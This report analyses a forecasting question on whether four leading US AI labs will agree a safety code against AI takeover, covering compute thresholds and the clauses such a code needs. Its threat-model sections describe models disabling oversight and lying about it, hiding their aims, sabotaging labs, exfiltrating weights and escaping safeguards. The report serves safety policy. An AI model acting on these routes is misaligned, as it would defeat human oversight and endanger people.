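# Will leading US AI labs agree on a shared safety code to prevent AI takeover?

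## What does the forecast ask, and what would count as a yes?

The "Long list of AI questions", posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2023, contains several hundred questions about the future of artificial intelligence. One is how likely "4 or more leading US labs" are to "agree an official safety-code designed partly to prevent AI takeover scenarios", with a separate answer for each of four deadlines: 2025, 2027, 2035 and 2045. Labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. A lab counts as leading if it has carried out a training run (the computation that produces a model) at least one-hundredth the size of the largest by any US organisation.

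David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research drafted the list. Nuño Sempere finished it and also posted it on a personal blog as *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023). They wrote it for Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), a large American grant-maker that wanted better models of where AI was going. The forecasting site Metaculus later built a series on some of the questions, according to *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research*.

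The authors graded each question's importance from one to three stars. The safety-code question got one star, "Lower Importance", so it came without the specific advice given only for three-star questions, such as running a tournament or paying for a longer research project. The authors also proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would settle unclear questions by its own judgment, and worded many questions to rely on it, but not this one. Since nobody has the job of ruling on this question, a forecaster has to decide what would count as a yes before estimating the probability.

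### What a takeover would be

In a takeover scenario, AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that matter, against the will of the people who should be controlling them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI gaining power from humanity losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to cause the second. Humanity could also lose power, as Bales notes, if a group of people used AI to seize it from everybody else, though some humans would still be in charge in that case.

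Official texts mostly use "loss of control", a broader term than "takeover", and they disagree on how broad it is. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that control lost in the EU's sense might be recoverable. They also quote a US Senate bill under which an AI system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions could qualify. Takeover is at the extreme end of this range, but it need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*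 (2026) includes futures in which people survive but are marginalised.

*Loss of control*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a four-step argument for why AI might take over. Humans will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. Such systems may be inclined to seek power, since money, computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. They might succeed in disempowering humanity. And people might build them without good enough safeguards.

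None of this requires a programmer to write a bad goal into the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that produced the intended behavior in training but not after the coin moved. In other laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

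Experts disagree about how much such results show. Some think that extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) treats the evidence so far as being about component abilities, which falls short of showing that current systems could cause full loss of control. The forecast depends on whether four labs take the possibility seriously enough to include it in a common document, regardless of which experts are right.

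Takeover differs from misuse and accidents in who, if anyone, intends harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks this way in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. In misuse, the user intends harm, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In an accident, which they call a mistake, no one intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Takeover belongs mainly under what they call misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

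These risks call for different precautions. Developers limit misuse by restricting who can use a model and what it will help with. Ordinary testing prevents many accidents. To guard against misalignment, Shah and colleagues want developers to treat the model itself as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. So a code could be strict about bioweapons and software faults and still contain nothing about takeover.

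Some cases are hard to classify, though. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the lab, which would be both misuse and misalignment. People might also gradually and willingly hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* counts this passive kind as loss of control too, but it fits "takeover" poorly because nobody's will is overridden.

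### Four tests, two readings

The answer is yes only if four conditions are met: enough leading labs take part, they reach a real agreement, the code is official, and one of its purposes is to prevent AI takeover.

The requirement of four labs looks like the simplest of these, because the only difficulty is finding out which companies meet the hundredfold threshold.

"Agree" is harder to interpret, but it apparently covers common acceptance of a text. Elsewhere in the list, Mathers and colleagues ask about a playbook of best practice that labs "claim to follow", and their follow-up question describes this as getting labs "to agree on such a doc". The missing preposition in this question could suggest a stricter reading, because in British usage to agree a code is to settle its terms together, rather than to accept one that somebody else has written. The labs would then have to make commitments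 to each other. But the missing preposition is weak evidence, since this is a one-star question whose definition of "leading" also lacks a closing quotation mark, and the wording may not have been chosen carefully.

The neighbouring questions help clarify "official". The authors ask separately about a "de-facto agreement" and a "public agreement" to limit the size of training runs, so they had the difference between tacit and open cooperation in mind. The companies themselves have to adopt the text, so an understanding between safety teams, or an open letter that employees sign in their own names, would not count. The question leaves open whether a government must also be involved, though nothing in the wording requires it. "Code" suggests rules of conduct that a lab could be caught breaking.

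The last condition is the least strict. Because of the word "partly", a code with nine pages on cyberattacks and one on models that resist shutdown would qualify. "Designed" refers to the drafters' intent, so the code does not have to work.

People could apply all this to the same facts and come to opposite answers, so it helps to fix two readings.

On the strict reading, a yes requires the labs to commit to one another to adopt specific measures, in a text that explicitly mentions loss of control. The commitment need not be legally enforceable, but a lab that quietly dropped it would be breaking its word to the others.

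On the loose reading, the answer is yes if four labs sign the same safety document and its scope plausibly covers loss of control. The promises may be vague, and the labs may make them to a government or the public instead of to each other. The choice between these two readings affects whether voluntary texts such as the White House accord of September 2026 count.

Two invented cases show how the readings behave.

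Suppose the chief executives of four leading labs publicly sign a one-page statement of principle, promising to develop advanced AI responsibly, keep it under human control and learn from one another's mistakes. On the loose reading, this barely counts as a yes, because it is one document with enough signatures and "under human control" plausibly covers takeover. Without that phrase, even the loose yes would be doubtful, since responsible development could mean almost anything. On the strict reading, the statement fails with or without that phrase. It contains no specific measure, and it would be hard to say what would violate it.

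Now suppose the same four labs sign nothing together, but each publishes its own safety policy, and the policies are nearly identical. All four name loss of control, list the same dangerous abilities, and commit the lab to halting development if a model shows those abilities before adequate safeguards are in place. This would probably do more to prevent takeover than the one-page statement, but it would count as a no on both readings, because there would be four separate documents and each lab could change its own without asking the others.

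That result is awkward, but the question is about coordination, and parallel policies are only weak evidence of it. Labs may have similar policies because they copy each other, hire from the same small pool of people, or respond to the same law. A small change would satisfy the loose reading, if each policy declared that the lab adopts a named common framework and the lab's officers signed that framework. If each lab also promised the others to follow the framework, that would satisfy the strict reading too.

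### Which day is "by 2027"?

The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2027" can mean by 1 January 2027 or by the end of that year. Mathers and colleagues didn't specify which in the safety-code question, but they did in others. They used "Jan 1st" in a question about the largest training run and "by end of" the year in one about the largest model.

"By 2027" could mean by the start of that year or by its end, and the two deadlines need separate estimates. Counting from early December 2026, the first leaves less than four weeks, so the forecast is largely about documents that the labs have already signed. The second leaves almost thirteen months, enough time to write a new text or revise an old one. The distinction matters less for the other dates. The 2025 deadline has passed on either reading, so a forecast for it is now a judgment about the historical record. For 2035 and 2045, an extra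 year is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### The neighbouring questions

The same list has three questions similar to the one about a safety code. They differ in what the labs have to do and how many labs have to do it.

| What must exist | Which labs | Dates | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official safety code, designed partly to prevent takeover | Four or more leading US labs | 2025, 2027, 2035, 2045 | One |
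| A private US standards organisation, designed partly to guard against takeover or existential risk | A majority of leading US labs | 2025, 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 | Two |
| A playbook of best safety practices that labs claim to follow | All leading US labs | 2025, 2030, 2035 | One |
| A public agreement to avoid training runs above a certain size | All leading US labs | 2025, 2028, 2033, 2040 | Three |

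The standards organisation is probably the easiest condition to satisfy, because labs that join get a say in the rules before they have to follow them, and only a majority of the leading labs has to join. If there are four or five leading labs, a majority is three, one fewer than the code requires. If there are six or seven, it is four, the same as for the code. If there are eight or more, the standards organisation needs more labs than the code does. Someone also has to set up the organisation with takeover among its concerns, so a general trade association would not count.

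Claiming to follow a playbook is even easier for a lab than joining an organisation. The lab doesn't have to sign anything with a competitor, the playbook need not mention takeover, and the claim counts whether or not it is true. But all the leading labs must make the claim, so if even one refuses, perhaps because it dislikes who wrote the playbook, the answer is no. If there were exactly four leading labs, the playbook condition would clearly be easier to meet than the code condition. If there were ten, getting four to sign a code might be easier than getting all ten to say they follow a playbook, at least on the loose reading.

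The limit on training runs is the hardest. It needs unanimous agreement, and a lab that keeps to it gives up a model it could otherwise have built. It is also more definite than a promise to be careful, because a run is either above the limit or below it, although outsiders may struggle to measure it. If at least four leading labs agreed to such a limit and named loss of control as a reason, they would come very close to a strict yes on the safety code too. An agreement on training limits would therefore be strong evidence for a code, much stronger than membership of a standards organisation, at least until that organisation's members had accepted some actual standards.

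## Which companies count as leading labs?

A company counts as a leading lab if its training runs are large enough, but hardly any company publishes their size, so outsiders have to estimate it. They measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. In the forecasting list, every operation counts as one, however precise the numbers are. Chips do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a lab that switches to less precise numbers can raise its count without using more chips or time.

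### Estimating a training run

If the hardware and the running time are known, the estimate is a multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data. *Compute-intensive models*, a table by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, lists 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as the hardware for Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI). An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If utilisation was 40%, which is typical for large runs, the cluster did about 4×10^19 operations a second and would have needed about 133 days to reach Epoch's estimate of 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Epoch also used a statement by xAI that Grok-3 took around 15 times as much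 computation as Grok-2. Epoch puts Grok-2 at 3×10^25 FLOP, which implies 4.5×10^26 for Grok-3, close to the first figure.

If the size of the model and the amount of training data are known, there is a different formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is also Epoch's figure.

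Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA (2026) released in June, has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, so using the full count would overestimate the run's compute tenfold.

Often the developer discloses too little for either formula. Epoch AI then estimates computation from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose computation is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Other estimates are much rougher. In its main database, Epoch labels a figure "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" for a factor of 10, and "speculative" for a factor of 30.

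Even a 30-fold error often doesn't change whether a company counts as a leading lab, because the threshold is so generous.

### The hundredfold threshold

The list has two definitions of a leading lab. The general definition, at the top of the list, requires a training run in the last two years that was within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. The safety-code question has its own definition, which makes the comparison with the largest US run and sets no time limit.

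The question's own definition should take priority because it was written for this case. Comparing labs with the largest American training run, rather than the largest in the world, makes no difference for now, because the largest known run is American. But dropping the time limit lets in companies whose big runs are several years old.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The cutoff is one-hundredth of that, or 5×10^24 FLOP. This is small by current standards. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would reach it in about two weeks.

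The cutoff rises with the largest run. An older Epoch AI analysis estimated that the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, the record would rise from 5×10^26 to 8×10^27 in two years, and the cutoff would be a hundredth of that, 8×10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4×10^25, is about 13 times today's cutoff but would fall short of that one. Even a record-breaking run would keep its lab qualified for only about 3.3 years, the time that fourfold growth takes to reach a factor of 100. At Epoch's newer estimate of fivefold growth, it would be 2.9 years. So the missing time limit matters less than it seems to, as long as growth continues.

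It is unclear whether this growth has continued. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it would now be about 5×10^27 and the cutoff would be 5×10^25. Nobody outside the labs knows of such a run, but the hardware for one exists. The largest data centre Epoch knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation it could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks. It is therefore safer to treat 5×10^24 as the cutoff's likely minimum.

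### The companies that pass

The table gives the most useful published estimate for each American company, which is not always the one for its largest model. All the estimates are Epoch's, and all except the one for Grok 4 come from a list that stops in mid-2025.

| Company | Model and estimated FLOP | Multiple of the 5×10^24 cutoff | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4, 5×10^26 | 100 | Yes, it sets the record |
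| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25 | 13 | Almost certainly |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0×10^25 | 10 | Almost certainly |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8×10^25 | 8 | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4×10^25 | 7 | Almost certainly |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8×10^25 | 4 | Very likely |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2, 1.0×10^25 | 2 | On paper |
| Microsoft | No estimate | Unknown | Probably |
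| Amazon | No estimate | Unknown | Probably |

SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are hard to dispute as leading labs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats them as the five largest frontier developers by computing power. Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but Google belongs on the list because it is an American company. For Anthropic, Epoch's highest estimate of training compute is 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but Epoch labels it speculative. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better supported. Anthropic indicated that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch infers a range of 1.1×10^25 to 10^26, and even the bottom of that range is twice the cutoff.

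Nvidia is better known for selling chips than for training models, but its Nemotron-4, from June 2024, counts under the question's definition, though it is too old for the list's general one. Epoch's estimate for that training run is among the more precise ones because it is based on the model's size and data. Nemotron 3 Ultra probably qualifies Nvidia under either definition. It has 55 billion active parameters, so it would pass the cutoff if Nvidia trained it on more than about 15 trillion tokens, slightly less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 two years earlier.

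Inflection AI still counts as a leading lab under the question's definition, although it has long since stopped competing with the largest labs. It reported its own training compute figure for Inflection-2 in 2023, and Microsoft hired most of its staff the following year. If Inflection were the fourth lab to sign a safety code, few people would accept that four leading labs had agreed. Inflection would be excluded if anyone has done a training run larger than 10^27 FLOP, because the cutoff would then be above its total.

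Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models, but there is little evidence of how large those training runs are. Epoch searched Microsoft's releases thoroughly and by mid-2025 had found none that it believed to be over 10^25. That is twice the cutoff, so a Microsoft model could have passed the cutoff without making Epoch's list. Epoch did not search Amazon's releases as thoroughly, so Amazon's absence from the list is even weaker evidence. Neither company lacks chips. Together with Google, Meta and Oracle, they held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

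To count, a lab must have performed the training run itself, not just owned the chips. Developers rent much of their computing power from others. When Anthropic trains a model in Amazon's data centre, for example, the run is Anthropic's. A company that downloads somebody else's model and adjusts it a little doesn't count either, because it did only the last small part of the computation.

Several foreign developers, including ByteDance in China and Mistral in France, would qualify on size alone. They could sign a code, but they wouldn't count towards the four.

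Five companies clearly count as leading labs, one very likely does and two probably do, plus Inflection. The number of clear cases is close to what forecasters expected. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) links to a question about the number of frontier labs at the end of 2025, which had a community forecast of 5.28.

### Does computation still identify the leaders?

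The threshold makes sense if the labs with the largest training runs also have the most capable models. This assumption was always approximate, and recent disclosures have made it look less accurate.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

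backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. Nesov considered a figure of 3×10^26 for Fable 5.0, but this is an outsider's guess.

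None of this removes Anthropic from the list, since a run of 10^25, a tenth of the ceiling Kaplan gave, would still be twice the cutoff. But it does weaken the case for ranking labs by computation, and so does the record-holder, Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other labs had made.

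Such improvements add up quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a lab needs only a sixth as much computation to reach the same level of ability as it did a year before. At that rate, the saving over two years is 36-fold, and a run of 5×10^24 FLOP in December 2026, the bare minimum for a leading lab, could match what would have taken 1.8×10^26 in December 2024, more than any known model had used by then. This assumes that the lab has the best current methods, which a lab so far behind in computation may well lack. Still, a company near the bottom of the range could be building quite dangerous systems.

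The cutoff could also wrongly exclude a leading lab, which could matter for the later deadlines. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. Suppose one lab does this while a less efficient competitor keeps making its runs bigger. Once the competitor reaches 10^28, the cutoff is 10^26, and the efficient lab no longer counts as leading even if its models are the best in the world. Reaching 10^28 from Grok 4's level takes 20-fold growth, or a little over two years at fourfold a year. A sensible judge would presumably still count the lab, but the question's wording gives no basis for doing so.

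Reinforcement learning also complicates the count. The formula based on parameters and tokens covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates a huge number of attempts at each task, and outsiders can't see how many. Epoch doesn't estimate the computation behind OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their test scores, partly because such models also use extra computation when they answer. An estimate that covers only pretraining can miss much of what makes a model good. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 is better than o3 at predicting text after pretraining, but it scores 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 scores 149.

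A lab can also save computation through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If both models belong to the same lab, the lab still qualifies because of its larger run. If the larger model belongs to a competitor, the lab may have a capable model despite having done only a small run. Outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated publicly that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

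The biggest difficulty is secrecy. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that developers had reported no figure for any of the models that have held the lead, and that nearly all those from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate. Ritchie notes that the companies know the numbers, because they need them for regulatory reporting, and could publish them within a day. Some models are not public at all. Kaplan's charts include three that Anthropic had built since August 2026 but not released, and OpenAI had at least one unreleased model in November. Any of these could have set a new record.

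Secrecy makes the exact cutoff hard to determine, but it probably wouldn't change whether four leading labs exist. Even using only the old estimates, Google and Meta would both drop out only if a hidden run exceeded 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's. By then, both would very likely have done larger runs themselves.

### Other ways to draw the line

Legislators have mostly preferred fixed compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier AI, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as 机器之心 notes.

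With a fixed threshold, a company can know in advance whether the law applies to it, but the threshold goes out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. The hundredfold rule avoids this problem because it moves with the record, but a company can't tell whether it qualifies without knowing its competitors' secrets.

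A fixed compute threshold can also be too high, because efficiency gains let developers train capable models with less compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, argued in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own would miss some capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic had treated 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. The proposal does not seem self-serving, since McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

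If the forecast question used a threshold of 10^26 instead of its hundredfold rule, it would be hard to find four leading labs. In Epoch's published estimates, only SpaceXAI is clearly above that threshold, with Anthropic as a speculative second. OpenAI and Google may well have crossed it since, but no public data confirms this. A threshold of 10^25 would give almost the same companies as the table.

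*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using training compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. It also advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

Industry bodies can choose their members without setting a numerical threshold. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for AI safety, in 2023. Membership was open to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, which the founders defined by ability compared with the best existing models. Members also had to show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to help with the Forum's work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These criteria can include Microsoft and Amazon without anyone knowing the size of their training runs, but they are a poor test of which labs matter, because a powerful lab with little interest in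 safety would fail them. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, has not yet defined a frontier model.

### Which four?

The number of leading labs affects how easily a code can succeed. Two refusals would defeat it if there are only five leading labs, but it would take five refusals if Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also count, bringing the total to eight.

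All signatures also count equally. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon could meet the requirement without OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or SpaceXAI, but a much stricter code signed only by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be one signature short.

A more likely outcome is that these three sign along with Microsoft or Amazon, which both already work with them in the Frontier Model Forum. That would make four leading labs if the fourth company's training runs are large enough to count, as they probably are. SpaceXAI, which has the largest known training run, and Meta could still be missing. One lab losing control of one model might be enough to cause a takeover, so a code could pass this test without covering the company where the danger is greatest.

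## What would a code need to contain to guard against takeover?

A code could count as a yes to this report's question and still do nothing to prevent a takeover. One way to work out what a useful code would contain is to list the ways a takeover could happen and ask what might stop each one.

### Routes to a takeover

In the simplest case, a lab builds a model with dangerous abilities and doesn't notice. Developers have to test a model after training to find out what it can do, because they don't design its abilities one by one. So a code needs to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the lab must add safeguards or stop, and require tests that show when a model has reached one.

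A model might also hide its aims, behaving well in tests and differently afterwards. Tests of ability would not reveal this, so the lab needs separate evidence of what the model tends to do when it has a choice, and monitoring that continues after testing ends.

A takeover could begin before a model is released, because labs use their own new models internally, sometimes with access to sensitive code and computers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats sabotage inside major AI companies as the most relevant case in the near term. A model working there could influence how the company trains later models and tamper with the evidence about whether they are safe. A code should therefore require tests before internal use as well as before release.

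The code should also cover how securely a lab isolates a model while testing it, because models have already escaped their developers' restrictions before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that models from several labs had escaped safeguards during testing. A code that applied only from release would not have covered these incidents, and even a rule about internal use might have come too late for some of them.

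Someone could also steal a model's weights (its trained parameters), or the model itself could copy them out of the lab. Whoever runs the copy can remove its safeguards, and the lab can no longer monitor it. A code would need security rules to prevent this.

Finally, AI could speed up AI research so much that the next model arrives before anyone finishes checking the last one. The code would need to set a threshold for automated research and require labs that cross it to halt until the checks are finished.

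These clauses work only if the labs follow them and the text stays up to date, so a code also needs incident reports, external auditors and a procedure for amendments.

### What each clause would have to settle

A capability threshold has to define a level of ability that people can recognise, which is hard for automated research. Anthropic's threshold for it is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

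Doubling the speed of progress is a higher bar than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and get three times as much out of each unit, for a 9-fold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the trigger doesn't apply if AI is only making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. A lab could therefore depend heavily on AI researchers without reaching the threshold, so long as the models couldn't replace all the human ones. This threshold makes sense for a rule about runaway speed, but a model that does half of a lab's research already has plenty of opportunity for sabotage.

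OpenAI's threshold is higher than Anthropic's. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises this threshold, which requires progress to run at five times the normal speed for "several months". If "several" means seven, OpenAI could make 35 months' worth of progress before the threshold applied. Seven months at Anthropic's twofold rate would yield 14 months' worth. Anthropic also counts acceleration that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

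Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a simple test to decide when a more demanding one is necessary. A model reaches a checkpoint if it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. That is a low threshold by late 2026, but reaching it only leads to harder tests, such as research tasks typical of a senior engineer at Meta. A shared code could sensibly copy this arrangement, because a low first threshold makes it less likely that a dangerous model goes unexamined.

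A code that requires **tests before internal use** would have to define when internal use begins. This is difficult because engineers try out unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and fully reviewing each one would be impractical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses this by singling out "high-risk internal deployments", in which staff use a model for work that could lead to severe harm, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems. A code could require a completed review only before such deployments.

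**Evidence about a model's aims** is different from evidence about its abilities, because a model may be able to deceive its developer and never do so. Labs look for such tendencies by giving models opportunities to misbehave and, increasingly, by studying their internal workings. Meta even publishes example pass marks: at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment, where the score is presumably the share of trials in which the model misbehaves. Outsiders can check such figures and can also see that they are lenient, since a model that misbehaved in nearly half of its trials would meet the second one.

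**Monitoring** means recording what a model does, flagging suspicious actions and having people investigate them. One useful thing to monitor is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Some training methods make this text less informative. Meta promises to disclose training changes that have this effect, and a shared code could require the same of every lab. It should also specify what happens when monitoring stops working. The highest loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a model so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" its evasion of human control. At that point a lab needs some other reason to believe the model is safe.

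**Security of the weights** is easier to specify because RAND, an American research organisation, has published a scale of security levels based on how capable an attacker the lab can withstand. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, and Anthropic recommends roughly the same level for automated research. Neither promises to reach it alone. Google DeepMind emphasises that the whole field would have to adopt it, and Anthropic lists it among its recommendations for the industry rather than its own plans. This seems to be the clause these two labs could agree on most easily. Anthropic also suggests that companies under a credible common regime would need less security, since they would not have to defend their weights against each other.

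**Incident reports** are most useful if they reach the other labs quickly, because models built in similar ways may fail in similar ways. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and published a brief on incident reporting in May 2026, according to its *Publications*. A code would have to add a definition of an incident and a reporting deadline. The definition would have to include near misses, such as a model trying and failing to disable a monitor, since a law that requires reports only of serious harm might not cover them.

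A **halting** clause needs to specify what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would decide. *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause too. But the proposals leave those three points open, and they depend on many companies in several countries stopping at the same time. A code among American labs could settle the three points, but it couldn't ensure that companies in other countries stopped too.

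**External auditors** must be competent and able to deliver bad news without losing their income. Anthropic has fairly strict criteria for the people who review its risk reports. They must have no financial interest in the company, and their organisation's success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire it. Finding enough such auditors may be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on a proposed federal framework, warns that there is not yet a system of certified assessors, or metrics for self-improvement and loss of control for them to apply.

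A shared code would differ most from labs' current policies in its **amendment** procedure. Each lab can now rewrite its own policy, and Anthropic published four revisions between April and July 2026. Under a shared code, the signatories would have to decide how many of them must approve a change, how much notice they get, and whether a lab can withdraw before a stricter rule takes effect. The halting clause would constrain labs very little if any of them could leave overnight.

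### How the labs' own frameworks compare

The labs could build on what their existing safety frameworks have in common. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve assigned responsibility for compliance and explained how the policy would be updated, and most had capability thresholds. However, METR compared older versions, and all five labs below have published new texts since April 2026.

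OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to severe risks. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. The table uses the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. The xAI column covers the company now called SpaceXAI.

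| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and AI research | Models could replace all researchers, or progress doubles | Three tiers, up to outperforming the best experts | Progress speeds up substantially, or models could replace any research team | Two-hour software tasks, then senior-level research | No figure for loss of control |
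| Model's aims | Alignment tests and study of internal workings | Tiers include ability to deceive | Regular assessment once a model may evade basic oversight | Example pass marks on two tests | Tests for deception and flattery |
| Internal use | Analysis within 30 days of finding a much riskier model | Covered "in some cases" | Approval before high-risk uses | Regular assessments, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | General rule that risk must be acceptable before use |
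| Monitoring | Plans to log all critical development work | Automated detection and human review after release | Extra monitoring of high-risk internal uses if needed | Plans to expand detection before and after release | Monitoring of released models |
| Weight security | Keeps current protections, recommends RAND level 4 for the industry | Encryption, access controls, outside audits | Recommends level "2+" to 4, depending on ability | Tighter access as risk rises | Encryption, access controls, outside evaluation |
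| Incidents | Serious breaches of policy go to the board, public notice optional | Reports to authorities where required | Aims to tell governments about unmitigated dangers | Reports critical incidents "as appropriate" | Reports to authorities where required |
| Halting | Delays if clearly ahead, or to match careful competitors | No release while risk is too high | No release or high-risk internal use while risk is too high | No further development at the critical level without adequate safeguards | Proceeds only if risk is acceptable |
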